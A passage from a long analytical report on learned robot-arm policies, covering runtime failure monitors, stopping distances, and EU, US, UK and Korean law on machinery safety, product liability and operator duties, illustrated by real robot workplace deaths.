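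The researchers tested this on two real arms. One had to reach a door handle while they disturbed it, for example by putting a hand in the way. It failed all 20 attempts without the monitor and succeeded in 15 of 20 with it. The other arm had to put a toy apple in a bowl while someone covered the camera or moved the bowl. With the monitor, its successes rose from 12 to 15 out of 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table shows how often the robots tried each response and how often the attempt then succeeded.

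| Response | Door handle: tried | Door handle: succeeded | Bowl: tried | Bowl: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 48 | 3 | 37 | 3 |
| Small movement | 45 | 3 | 31 | 2 |
| Return to a starting position | 42 | 9 | 29 | 7 |

Pausing alone rarely worked, whereas in the simulated obstacle tests in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, an imposed pause restored most of the lost performance. One reason may be that the researchers removed each disturbance in the bowl task after 5 to 8 seconds, so a pause of 4 to 5 seconds would usually have ended too soon. False alarms, many caused by images blurred by the robot's own motion, also added to the number of attempts.

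Returning to the start was the best response for task success, but it could be the most dangerous one beside a person, because the arm makes a large movement just when something unexpected is nearby. A 2 cm movement could also trap a finger against a box. The five-second pause has a risk too, since a worker who saw the arm stop might reach in just before it resumed. A safer design would keep the palletising arm still until a sensor that doesn't depend on the policy showed that the area was clear.

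*RESCUE* (2026) proposes judging monitors by whether their alarms are worth acting on. It returns the robot and policy to a saved state, tries different interventions and compares how much effort it takes to complete the task after each one. This comparison is more useful to an operator than a detection rate, because an alarm has little value if nothing the robot does next improves the outcome. For a warehouse, the comparison would need to count injuries as well as unfinished pallets.

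### Warning time and stopping time

Using the figures assumed earlier, the palletising arm needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to brake from 1 m/s. It keeps moving at full speed until the alarm triggers the brakes. The next table shows the total distance it travels after a hand appears, under different kinds of monitor.

| What triggers the stop | Longest delay before braking | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
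| Laser scanner | 0.1 s | 0.25 m |
| Monitor that checks 15 images a second | 0.13 s | 0.28 m |
| Monitor that checks once per 0.8-second action chunk | 0.8 s | 0.95 m |
| Monitor that needs three abnormal checks in a row | 2.4 s | 2.55 m |

The second row includes one image interval for waiting and one for processing, and the last two rows leave out computing time. Santhanam and colleagues' monitor ran at 15 images a second on a laptop, so a learned monitor could react almost as fast as a scanner if it acted on a single image.

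False alarms would interrupt the arm constantly. In a test on 467 labelled images, the monitor found 82.3% of the abnormal ones, and 73.8% of its alarms were correct. That means it raised about 28 false alarms on 371 normal images, or 7.5%. At 15 images a second, this would be about one false alarm every second if the errors were evenly spread. In practice they would come in bursts, such as when the arm moves quickly and blurs the picture, but the arm would still get hardly any work done.

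Engineers can reduce false alarms by combining several readings. Römer and colleagues add up the scores for how unusual the robot's images are over a window of recent checks. They found that relying on a single check set off alarms in most successful runs and gave little extra warning. With the window, a very high score can still push the total over the threshold early, but a moderately unusual image has to persist. If a hand is in front of the arm for only half a second, the total may not rise enough to trigger an alarm.

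Most published warning times don't show how long the monitor takes to respond to a sudden event. Römer and colleagues measure from the start of the run, so a warning at 30% of the longest permitted run would come after 9 seconds if the limit were 30 seconds. Agia reports an average of 9.6 seconds for the chair task, some of which may have passed before anything went wrong. The averages also include only the failures the monitor caught, so a monitor that misses the difficult ones can look fast.

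*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* comes closer to measuring useful warning time. In the stove task, the alarm came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. That is several times longer than the arm needs to brake, but the operator probably stopped the robot some time after the trouble began. If the arm had been swinging towards someone, the alarm might still have come after it hit them.

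Sentinel's vision-language model is far too slow for this purpose. Agia measured an average response time of 14 seconds from GPT-4o, which he queried over the internet. That is almost half of the palletising arm's cycle. Newer models may answer faster. Agia uses the model only to detect a lack of progress, where a delay of a few seconds does little harm. He also states that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and doesn't aim to predict them.

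According to *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), existing monitors commonly estimate the current risk without predicting the consequences of the movement that the policy has just proposed. The paper's monitor adds this prediction, so it could in principle stop a swing towards a person's hand before the swing begins. The paper reports a good balance between accuracy and early warning in simulation and on real robots.

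Forecasting the arm's movements doesn't help until the hand is in view. A hand that appears 0.5 m from the arm's path and moves at 1.6 m/s reaches it in about 0.31 seconds, but even the monitor that checks 15 images a second needs up to 0.43 seconds to stop the arm. A camera with a wider view would give more time. Integrators place a scanner's boundary well away from the arm for the same reason.

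Contact can also go undetected. In one example from Santhanam and colleagues, the gripper struck the door handle and the monitor raised no alarm. They attribute most of the remaining failures in that task to missed events that led to such collisions, and suggest adding force or sound measurements. On an arm working beside people, a force sensor would detect a blow only after it had started, so it could limit the injury but not prevent the contact.

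Monitors have more time when a problem builds up gradually. A poor grip, a leaning stack or an arm drifting off course may develop over several seconds. If the monitor detects a poor grip early, the arm can put the box down and grip it again, and nobody has to come over. If this prevented half of the dropped boxes, reach-ins would fall from about 58 a year to 29, and the scanner would have to protect someone half as often.

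## What the law requires of manufacturers

No test or monitor described so far catches every dangerous movement, so the law must determine how much of the remaining danger a manufacturer should have anticipated. Safety law does this before the sale, through rules on design and inspection, and product liability law does it after an injury, when a court decides who pays. European rules on both depend mostly on whether the manufacturer could foresee the hazard and the behaviour of people near the arm, and seldom require anyone to have predicted the network's particular mistake. Under US law, manufacturers can argue somewhat more easily that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

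### Predictable people and abnormal situations

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines that companies sell or first use in the EU. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French organisation that follows workplace risks. (The text as first printed has 14 January.)

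Annex III contains the requirements, including a risk assessment. Its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse covers any departure from the instructions that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour", such as a worker grabbing at a falling box. Grabbing at the box still counts as foreseeable misuse if the manual forbids it, because the definition covers only departures from the instructions. The manufacturer must also design the machine to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk.

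These duties have limits. Recital 69, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, refers to conditions of use that could result from lawful and readily predictable behaviour, which probably don't include a burglar climbing the fence at night. The detailed requirements apply only to hazards that exist under the conditions the manufacturer foresaw or "in foreseeable abnormal situations". A burst box, a knocked camera and low sun through a loading door all seem foreseeable in a warehouse. A manufacturer presumably can't avoid the requirements by choosing not to consider such situations, because they apply to any abnormal situation that was foreseeable, even if nobody foresaw it.

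The requirements for control systems, in section 1.2.1, differ in whether they mention foreseeability at all.

| What must not lead to danger | Limited to what is reasonably foreseeable? |
|---|---|
| Malicious attempts by outsiders | Yes |
| Human errors during operation | Yes |
| Faults in the hardware or logic of the control system | No |
| Errors in the control system's logic | No |
| A load that falls or flies out of the machine | No |

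If a policy swings the arm towards a hand, that looks like an error in the control system's logic, and the manufacturer can't defend itself by saying the error was unforeseeable. It could argue that a trained network has no "logic" in this sense, or that the network did exactly what its training made it do. I doubt a regulator would accept either argument, because the clause would then not cover the systems most likely to make such errors.

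The requirement allows a policy to make errors as long as they don't become dangerous, and a scanner and a speed limit can achieve that. Under Annex III, if the state of the art makes some objectives unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close to them as possible.

Extra rules cover machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. The risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale and would arise from the intended evolution of that behaviour. If the palletising arm keeps learning on site to work faster, its manufacturer must assess the foreseeable hazards of that learning. The control system must also keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space", and someone must be able to correct the machine at any time. An ordinary safety function can keep the arm inside a space, but keeping it to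 its task is harder, because an arm that has learned to pick up unfamiliar boxes may also pick up a worker's toolbox.

Where relevant, such a machine should also communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. The example arm plans only 0.8 seconds ahead, so it could announce little more than its next movement. That may be too little warning for someone who is already reaching in.

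### Retraining and the legal manufacturer

The regulation's definition of a manufacturer is broader than the everyday one. A robot arm sold without a gripper or a specific job will often be "partly completed machinery", to which only some requirements apply. An integrator that builds the arm into a palletising cell and markets the cell under its own name takes on a manufacturer's full duties, as does a warehouse company that builds a cell for its own use.

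A business that makes a "substantial modification" also becomes the manufacturer of the modified machine. The change can be digital, which makes this rule important for learned policies. It has to meet three conditions:

- The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that mean altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

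Suppose the warehouse retrains the arm on its own recordings and the new policy drops more boxes. The risk has increased, but if the existing scanner is still enough, the third condition isn't met and the warehouse doesn't become the manufacturer. If the new policy needs a second scanner wired into the safety controller, the warehouse probably does become the manufacturer.

A manufacturer that invites its customers to retrain the arm has foreseen the change, so it can't easily treat the retrained arm as someone else's product. Under Recital 32, its risk assessment should also cover the software updates it foresaw when it sold the machine. A sensible manufacturer would therefore assess the machine as if the retrained policy could send the arm any command.

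A company that supplies only the policy may have no duties under this regulation. Software sold separately counts as a safety component if its purpose is to perform a safety function, and a policy that stacks boxes does not have that purpose. The business that puts the policy into the arm is responsible for its effects, though it may know little about the training data.

Some duties continue after the sale. The manufacturer must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years. Where the risks warrant it, the manufacturer must also test samples of machines already on the market and, if necessary, keep a register of complaints. If it has reason to believe that a machine doesn't comply, it must correct, withdraw or recall the machine immediately, and must tell the national authorities if there is a risk to people. Once customers report the low-sun failure, for example, the manufacturer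 would find it hard to claim that it had no reason to act.

### Outside checks on safety systems that use machine learning

Most manufacturers assess their own machines, declare them compliant and attach the CE mark. Annex I lists the exceptions. For products in its Part A, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out assessments. The body can examine a sample design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or check an individual machine.

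Part A includes safety components with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", and machines with such systems built in. For a machine, the outside assessment covers only that system. Part B includes devices that detect people and logic units for safety functions. Manufacturers may assess these products themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has officially listed, and a product that follows them is presumed to comply.

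A neural network that only moves the arm triggers neither procedure. The manufacturer of a fenced palletising arm could therefore declare that the arm complies without any outsider examining the network or its training data.

The answer changes if the manufacturer relies on the policy to avoid people. For example, if the manufacturer decides in its risk assessment that no scanner is needed because the policy was trained to avoid hands, the policy is performing a safety function, and the manufacturer has to check whether it belongs in Part A.

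### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

Most trained networks stop learning before the customer receives them and don't change until someone installs a new version. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether Part A covers such networks.

*Self evolving behaviour in machinery*, by the certification company Intertek, takes the broad view. Cristal Standards (2025) argues more fully that the regulation applies according to what a system can do, not when it learned to do it. A frozen network still responds to inputs nobody programmed it for, and its behaviour emerged from learning. The article gives the example of a pre-trained network that detects anomalies in factory equipment. Intertek sells assessments of this kind, so it would gain from the broad reading, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

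The regulation's text supports both sides. Recital 55 excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions", and seems to require both conditions. A frozen network seems to meet the first because it can no longer learn, but nobody programmed it in the ordinary sense. Annex III refers to an intended evolution during the machine's lifecycle, which sounds like change after the sale. But recital 54 gives the systems' data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for outside assessment, and a frozen network is as opaque and dependent on data as one that is still learning.

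I find the broad reading more persuasive for safety purposes, because the failures described earlier came from networks that had stopped learning. But the narrow reading better fits the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving", and a court might prefer it. The table shows what each reading would mean for the palletising arm.

| Design | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy moves the arm, laser scanner stops it | No outside assessment of the policy | Same |
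| Person detector that keeps learning on site | Outside assessment | Same |
| Frozen person detector sold separately | Outside assessment | Outside assessment, unless harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement |
| Frozen person detector built in by the arm's manufacturer | Outside assessment | Probably self-assessment |

The dispute matters most for the last row. EUROGIP reports that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation, so even on the narrow reading, the maker of a separately sold detector would probably need a notified body for now. A manufacturer that builds the same detector into its own robot arm could avoid using one.

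Four European associations asked to postpone the Part A rules on machine learning by at least 24 months because nobody had settled what the wording meant, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. They represent makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials-handling equipment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay in November 2025, arguing that outside assessment is crucial for machines that use AI as a safety function. The associations dropped the AI request without giving a reason in their March 2026 position paper and kept only the one on cybersecurity.

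Official guidance may eventually help, though it won't be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of a new guide on 5 November 2026. The chapter on AI safety functions was not among them, and in October the editors had reported that its draft still lacked full approval.

### Moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct rules

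The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies its strictest product duties to "high-risk" AI. An AI system that is a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs third-party assessment under a law listed in the act's Annex I. Until July 2026, Annex I listed machinery in Section A, where the AI Act's duties apply directly alongside the product's own law. The manufacturer of a robot arm that uses a learned model to detect people would have had to comply with both.

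The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery to Section B, where only a few of the AI Act's articles apply. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's main requirements, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and robustness, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

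The data requirement is especially relevant to curated training sets. Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The provider must also identify gaps or shortcomings in the data that would prevent compliance and work out how to address them. If the Commission carries this over faithfully, a manufacturer that trained a person detector on recordings without reaching hands would have to identify that gap and work out how to address it.

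The requirement probably wouldn't apply to the policy that moves the arm. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The second part could cover the policy, since a malfunction can swing the arm into someone. But recital 7 excludes systems that serve only automation or performance, and an arm whose policy has no safety function doesn't need third-party assessment anyway. The strictest rules on training data would therefore apply only to the network that stops the arm. How serious this gap is depends on how good the stop is. It matters little with a level d scanner, but someone already inside the guards, or standing under a poorly gripped box, depends more on the policy.

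### Duplication and dilution

Manufacturers argued that two overlapping laws added cost without adding safety. VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, asked for this move to Section B. Plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* reports the association's argument that machine safety law is already strict and covers AI, so lawmakers could simplify the rules without creating loopholes. EUROGIP explains that under the new arrangement, a manufacturer should not in principle have to assess its AI component under one law and the complete machine under another.

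VDMA was less happy with the earlier compromises that lawmakers discussed. It warned that a halfway solution could be more confusing than the original rules, which it said it would rather keep. It also wanted to limit the definition of a safety component to parts the machine can run without. That would clearly have excluded a learned policy, because the arm can't move without it. The final text doesn't include this change.

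In an article for Social Europe, the ETUC objects to moving machinery out of the AI Act. It describes a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision. When a colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system doesn't recognise a person, and the driver has to brake instead. Nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. The ETUC argues that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, so moving machinery out creates an unnecessary risk that the replacement rules will be weaker. Until those rules exist, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply, but the ETUC points out that a standard can't create a protection the law doesn't contain.

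The concern about the interim is easy to overstate, because the same Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products to 2 August 2028. Those rules would not have protected forklift drivers before then even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The Machinery Regulation's requirements, including its ban on errors in control logic that lead to danger, start about 18 months earlier. EUROGIP describes the reform as a reorganisation of duties whose effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

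The objection is stronger for the period after 2028 and for records. The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous, self-evolving machines to record data on the decisions of software that performs safety functions, and to keep it for a year. But the data serves only to prove compliance when a national authority asks for it, and the rule gives drivers and union safety representatives no right to see it.

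The definition of a safety component could also cause problems. Under recital 7, a system's provider decides its intended purpose, and systems meant solely for user assistance are not safety components. Automatic emergency braking seems clearly meant to prevent injury. A system that only highlights pedestrians on the driver's screen is easier to describe as assistance, though a driver who relies on it may be in just as much danger when it fails.

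### Compensation for injuries in the EU

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, sets the EU's rules on liability without fault for defective products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers earlier products.

The new directive treats software as a product. The supplier of a palletising policy could therefore be liable as the maker of a defective component, although it may have no duties under the Machinery Regulation. An injured worker can claim against either company, or both. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability, so an operator that retrains an arm could also become liable.

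A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Courts consider how people will foreseeably use it, the effect of any ability to keep learning, and the applicable safety requirements, including those in the Machinery Regulation. A robot arm without an enforced speed limit could be defective because a worker may expect one, or because Annex III of that regulation effectively requires one.

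The injured person still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. If the product uses a neural network, proving this could be practically impossible without the manufacturer's records, so the directive helps the injured person in several ways.

| Rule | When it applies | Example with the palletising arm |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of evidence | The claimant has made a plausible case | A court orders the release of training recordings, curation rules and trial results |
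| Presumption of a defect | The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | The company refuses to hand over its trial results |
| Presumption of a defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury | The arm has no device to stop it when someone comes close |
| Presumption of a defect | An obvious malfunction caused the injury in foreseeable use | The arm speeds up towards a hand in full view |
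| Presumption of a defect, a causal link or both | Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or link is likely | Experts can't tell whether the sleeve or the sunlight confused the network |

Courts limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The manufacturer can rebut any of the presumptions. In the malfunction case, it could show that the arm was moving normally and that the worker had disabled the scanner.

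A company that deletes every slow recording during curation may also be deleting its best evidence that it considered people near the arm. A company that kept and labelled these recordings could show what it knew and how it responded. Disclosure may also expose weaknesses the company found and did not fix, but the presumption makes withholding evidence a poor alternative.

### The development-risk defence

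A manufacturer can escape liability under the directive if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, when the product reached the market or while the manufacturer still controlled it, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A manufacturer that keeps updating the arm's policy may therefore have to prove that later knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect either.

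The word "objective" makes the defence narrow. In a 1997 case between the European Commission and the United Kingdom, the EU's Court of Justice held that the test concerns the most advanced knowledge available, not what a particular manufacturer knew or what was usual in its industry. The knowledge must have been accessible at the time, so a result that nobody could reasonably have found might not count.

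One hundred hours of staged trials would probably have revealed the palletising arm's low-sun failure. Since methods for finding the weakness existed, the manufacturer could hardly claim that nobody could have discovered it. Arguing that a reasonable company might have stopped after 500 trials could be a good answer to a negligence claim, but it would do little good here.

A fault that appears once in a million reach-ins is a harder case. One arm would need years of trials to find it, but 100 arms could find it in three weeks. Read literally, the defence fails because the fault was discoverable with existing knowledge, however unreasonable it would be to expect such a test. A court might hesitate to go that far. The manufacturer could also argue that the fault depends on a combination of conditions nobody would have staged, so more trials of the usual kind would never have found it.

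The 2001 English judgment *A v National Blood Authority* suggests an even stricter answer. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when no test could find the virus in a given bag of blood. The court rejected the defence because the producers knew that some blood was infected, even though they couldn't tell which. Many published results show learned policies failing in unfamiliar scenes. Under the court's reasoning, a robot maker that knows its policy will have some hidden weaknesses could not rely on the defence just because it was unable to find a particular one.

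The comparison with infected blood is imperfect, because infected blood was a known kind of danger, while a network may fail in ways nobody has described. Whether the danger was discoverable depends again on how broadly we describe the accident. "The policy sometimes moves dangerously near people" was discoverable years ago, but "the policy misreads grey sleeves at sunset" may not have been. I think the broad description is more natural in a product liability case, because the claimant complains that the arm was unsafe, not that the network's reasoning was faulty.

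The new directive also lets member states keep existing exclusions of the defence, and add new ones for particular categories of product if those exclusions are proportionate and serve the public interest. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg had excluded the defence altogether. A manufacturer selling the same robot arm across Europe therefore can't count on the defence everywhere.

### Design, warnings and the state of the art in the United States

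In the US, product liability comes mainly from state law, so the tests vary. An influential summary, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on products liability, bases both design and warning claims on foreseeable risks. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced those risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Some states use a different or additional test, which is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

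The alternative design could be a scanner, a lower speed limit or different training data. A scanner is much easier to argue for, because the worker's expert can show that scanners existed, what they cost and that one would have stopped the arm in time. To argue for different data, the expert would have to retrain the policy on recordings that include hands and show that it would probably have avoided this injury. The obstacle experiments showed that such retraining can help greatly, but a result from a simulator or a laboratory arm may not persuade a jury that retraining would have prevented this injury in the warehouse.

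A manufacturer can face a claim for failure to warn, but in many states it doesn't have to warn about obvious dangers, such as a moving arm hitting people. It is much less obvious that a robot moving smoothly around boxes may have been trained on data with no people in it. An operator who knew this could use it to decide where people may stand.

Manufacturers can argue that their product matched the state of the art, meaning the knowledge and technology available when they sold it. In some states this is a complete defence, and in others it is evidence for the jury to weigh. It resembles the European development-risk defence but is usually more generous to manufacturers, since it often covers whether a safer design was practical as well as whether anyone could have discovered the danger. For the low-sun failure, the manufacturer might show that no affordable sensor worked in that glare. The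 worker could reply that the manufacturer could have set a lower speed limit without any new technology.

Under Michigan's statutes, an injured person making a design claim generally has to show that a practical and technically feasible alternative was available when the product left the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer has a duty to warn only if it knew, or should have known, of the risk from information reasonably available at that time. Misuse blocks a claim unless it was reasonably foreseeable, which the judge decides, not the jury.

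These rules were the background to a suit over the death of Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at a car-parts plant in Ionia, Michigan. A robot crushed her head in 2015 while she was working on the production line. Her husband sued several companies in federal court in 2017, including the integrator Prodomax and suppliers of the robots and equipment. He alleged that the robot had come from a neighbouring section of the line and should never have been able to enter hers.

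The complaint is about the missing barrier between one section and the next, so it doesn't depend on anyone predicting why the robot moved. Maintenance staff have to enter robot cells, so their presence is foreseeable. If a learned policy had sent the robot through the same gap, the claimant could have made the same argument. The integrator might have blamed the policy's supplier, but the feasible alternative would still have been a device that kept the robot in its own section.

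## What the law requires of operators, and what past accidents show

The operator decides who enters the robot's working area, whether the power is off at the time and whether the scanner stays plugged in. Workplace safety law imposes duties on the operator even if the manufacturer has met all of its duties. Because US employees can seldom sue their employer, regulators there enforce most of the operator's duties.

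### Recognized hazards in the United States

OSHA has no standard specifically for industrial robots. It relies on its general rules on guarding machines and cutting power. Where no specific rule applies, it uses the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation, OSHA has to show four things:

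- Employees faced a hazard at work.
- The employer or its industry recognised the hazard, or it was obvious.
- The hazard was likely to cause death or serious harm.
- A feasible measure would have removed or substantially reduced it.

A blow from a moving robot arm is a well-recognised hazard, and OSHA's 1987 guidance on robots covered it. OSHA doesn't have to show that a warehouse knew the robot's policy would misread a grey sleeve, because the hazard is the moving arm. In the example of the humanoid that mixes cleaning products, an operator could more plausibly argue that the hazard wasn't recognised, since few warehouses have considered it.

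In *National Realty* (1973), a case about a foreman who died while riding on the running board of a loader, a federal appeals court held that the clause requires employers to eliminate only preventable hazards. That excludes conduct so odd that conscientious experts in the industry would not plan for it, but they would plan for someone grabbing a fallen box.

An employer can also recognise a hazard without being able to predict when it will cause harm. In 2010, a killer whale killed the trainer Dawn Brancheau at SeaWorld in Orlando. SeaWorld argued that its training methods and precautions had made close contact safe enough. A federal appeals court upheld OSHA's citation in 2014 by two votes to one, partly because earlier incidents and the precautions themselves showed that SeaWorld knew of the danger. The dissenting judge thought OSHA should not regulate the inherent risks of sport and entertainment,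 an objection a warehouse operator couldn't use. A robot arm controlled by a learned policy presents a similar hazard, because it nearly always behaves well but nobody can list the situations in which it won't.

### Cutting the power before maintenance

OSHA's lockout/tagout rule applies when people service or maintain a machine that could hurt them by starting unexpectedly. Workers shut the machine down, disconnect it from its energy sources, and attach a lock or, in some cases, a warning tag. They release any stored energy, such as air pressure in a gripper, and check that the machine is de-energized. Each worker normally has a personal lock and removes it only after finishing. Before anyone restores power, someone must check that everybody is clear.

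Using a stop button or any other control-circuit device does not count as disconnecting the power, so an interlocked gate on the palletising arm doesn't satisfy the rule by itself. If the interlock fails or someone has bypassed it, a power switch locked in the off position still protects the person inside.

Employers must also train workers, inspect the lockout procedure every year and keep people protected when shifts change. CBS News Detroit's *USPS fined amid investigation into worker's death at Michigan distribution center* (2026) reports that after a conveyor trapped and killed Nicholas Acker in November 2025, OSHA cited the US Postal Service for missing inspections, missing training and the lack of a group lockout device. The fines came to $26,481, down from an initial $66,250.

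Full lockout is awkward for an arm that stops often. The monitor in the earlier example would raise about 5,760 false alarms a year. If workers locked the arm out for five minutes each time, it would lose about 480 hours, or a tenth of its operating year. The rule has an exception for minor tasks that are routine, repetitive and integral to production, provided other measures protect the worker effectively. Clearing a jam through an interlocked gate may qualify, but repairing the gripper would not. An operator that has to read the exception too broadly to cover its stops should probably fix their cause.

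### British and EU duties

Under the UK's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must protect their workers, and others whom their work affects, "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This is stricter than the Hand formula. The sensor in the earlier calculation would prevent about $20,700 of losses a year. If it cost $30,000 a year, omitting it would not be careless under the formula, but a British employer would probably still have to fit it, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable.

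The offence is exposing people to a risk, so prosecutors don't have to show that the particular accident was foreseeable. In a 2011 case about a worker crushed by a machine at a sweet factory, the Court of Appeal accepted that foreseeability helps to decide whether there was a real risk, but didn't require the employer to have foreseen how the accident would happen. Separate regulations on work equipment require employers to guard dangerous moving parts as far as practicable, which leaves little room for arguments about cost.

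The EU's Work Equipment Directive, 2009/104/EC, has similar rules. Employers must choose suitable equipment, keep people away from moving parts or stop the parts before anyone reaches them, and make sure that a stopped machine restarts only through deliberate action. The person at the main controls must be able to see that nobody is in danger. Where that is impossible, the machine must give a warning before it starts. The directive also requires special inspections after events that could make equipment unsafe, such as modifications. Retraining a policy seems to count as a modification, although the directive predates learned robots.

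EU law lets member states excuse employers for unusual and unforeseeable circumstances beyond their control, or for exceptional events whose consequences no amount of care could have avoided. The palletising arm's low-sun failure might qualify the first time it happens, but an accident involving a person reaching for a fallen box would not. In 2007, the EU's Court of Justice rejected the Commission's claim that the wording of British law gave employers a wider excuse than EU law allows.

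### Operators that retrain or modify a robot

An operator keeps its workplace duties however it changes the robot, and some changes also make the operator the manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation. The table compares the two sets of duties for the palletising arm.

| What the operator does | Does it become the manufacturer in the EU? | What it must do as an employer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains the policy as the manual allows | No | Reassess the risk and inspect the arm before use |
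| Retrains it in an unplanned way, and the existing scanner is still enough | No | The same, with particular attention to new movements and dropped loads |
| Raises the top speed, and has to wire another scanner into the safety controller | Probably | Keep people away until the new stop works |
| Buys an arm, a gripper and a policy, and builds its own cell | Yes | Inspect the cell before first use |
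| Unplugs the scanner | Probably not | Plug it back in, because running the arm unprotected breaks the law |

Operators are most likely to overlook the second row. A shift supervisor who deletes slow recordings from the training data and retrains the arm overnight may trigger none of a manufacturer's duties, but the risk assessment on file still describes the arm as it was before retraining.

The US has no single federal test for when an operator becomes a manufacturer. If an operator modifies a robot arm and someone is hurt, the original manufacturer will probably argue that the modification caused the injury. Most states don't let employees sue their own employer as the maker of a machine, so the operator's added legal risk comes mainly from contractors' staff and visitors.

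### Ottogi SF and restarts with someone inside

Robots have killed workers inside their cells for decades. In 1981, a robot at a Kawasaki plant in Japan killed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker who had entered its area without fully shutting it down. According to OSHA's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016), Regina Allen Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker, entered a robot station with three colleagues to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted and crushed her. OSHA cited her employer, Ajin USA, and two staffing agencies for 27 violations. Ajin pleaded guilty in 2020 to a federal crime over its lockout failures.

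A similar accident happened on 21 September 2026 at a food factory in Goseong, South Korea, run by Ottogi SF, an affiliate of Ottogi. In *고성 오뚜기 관계사 공장서 노동자 끼임 사망 사고…경찰 등 조사*, the Seoul Shinmun reporter 이 (2026) writes that a robotic palletiser developed a fault while workers were testing it on export goods. They stopped it and dealt with the fault, but a contractor's employee in his forties was still inside, tidying products on a pallet, when it restarted. The machine crushed his upper body, and he died four days later.

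According to Ottogi's disclosure to investors, reported in 뉴스토마토's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026), two workers had gone in to check the fault. One came out, thought the other had too, and pressed the reset button. This is the company's account, and the authorities are still investigating.

South Korea's labour ministry found that nobody had applied the lockout and warning signs required for repair and inspection, according to the broadcaster KNN's report *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* (최, 2026). The ministry also found that the man normally drove a forklift. Investigators are examining how he came to be checking a robot and whether supervisors were in place.

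None of these reports mentions a learned model, and one would have made little difference, because a learned palletiser, like a programmed one, would have moved when someone pressed reset. The hazard was familiar enough for specific rules to exist, including the restart interlocks in the 2025 robot standard. Japan requires employers to set a signal before starting a machine if the start could endanger workers. *労働安全衛生法違反の疑いで書類送検* (2026), a press release from the labour inspectorate 羽曳野労働基準監督署, describes an ice company that the inspectorate referred to prosecutors for allegedly setting no such signal. An ice-raking machine had started during cleaning and struck three workers.

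Learned control could make these accidents more common without directly causing any of them. Suppose the person at the controls wrongly believes the cell is empty once in 10,000 restarts. If workers entered only for the example arm's 58 fallen boxes a year, this mistake would happen about once in 170 years. If they also entered for 5,760 false alarms a year, it would happen about once in 21 months.

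Nobody had established legal responsibility for the Ottogi death by early October. The factory falls under South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act. The Supreme Court (대법원 (2026)) said in January that the act punishes owners, responsible executives and companies that cause serious accidents by breaching safety duties. An executive convicted over a death faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won.

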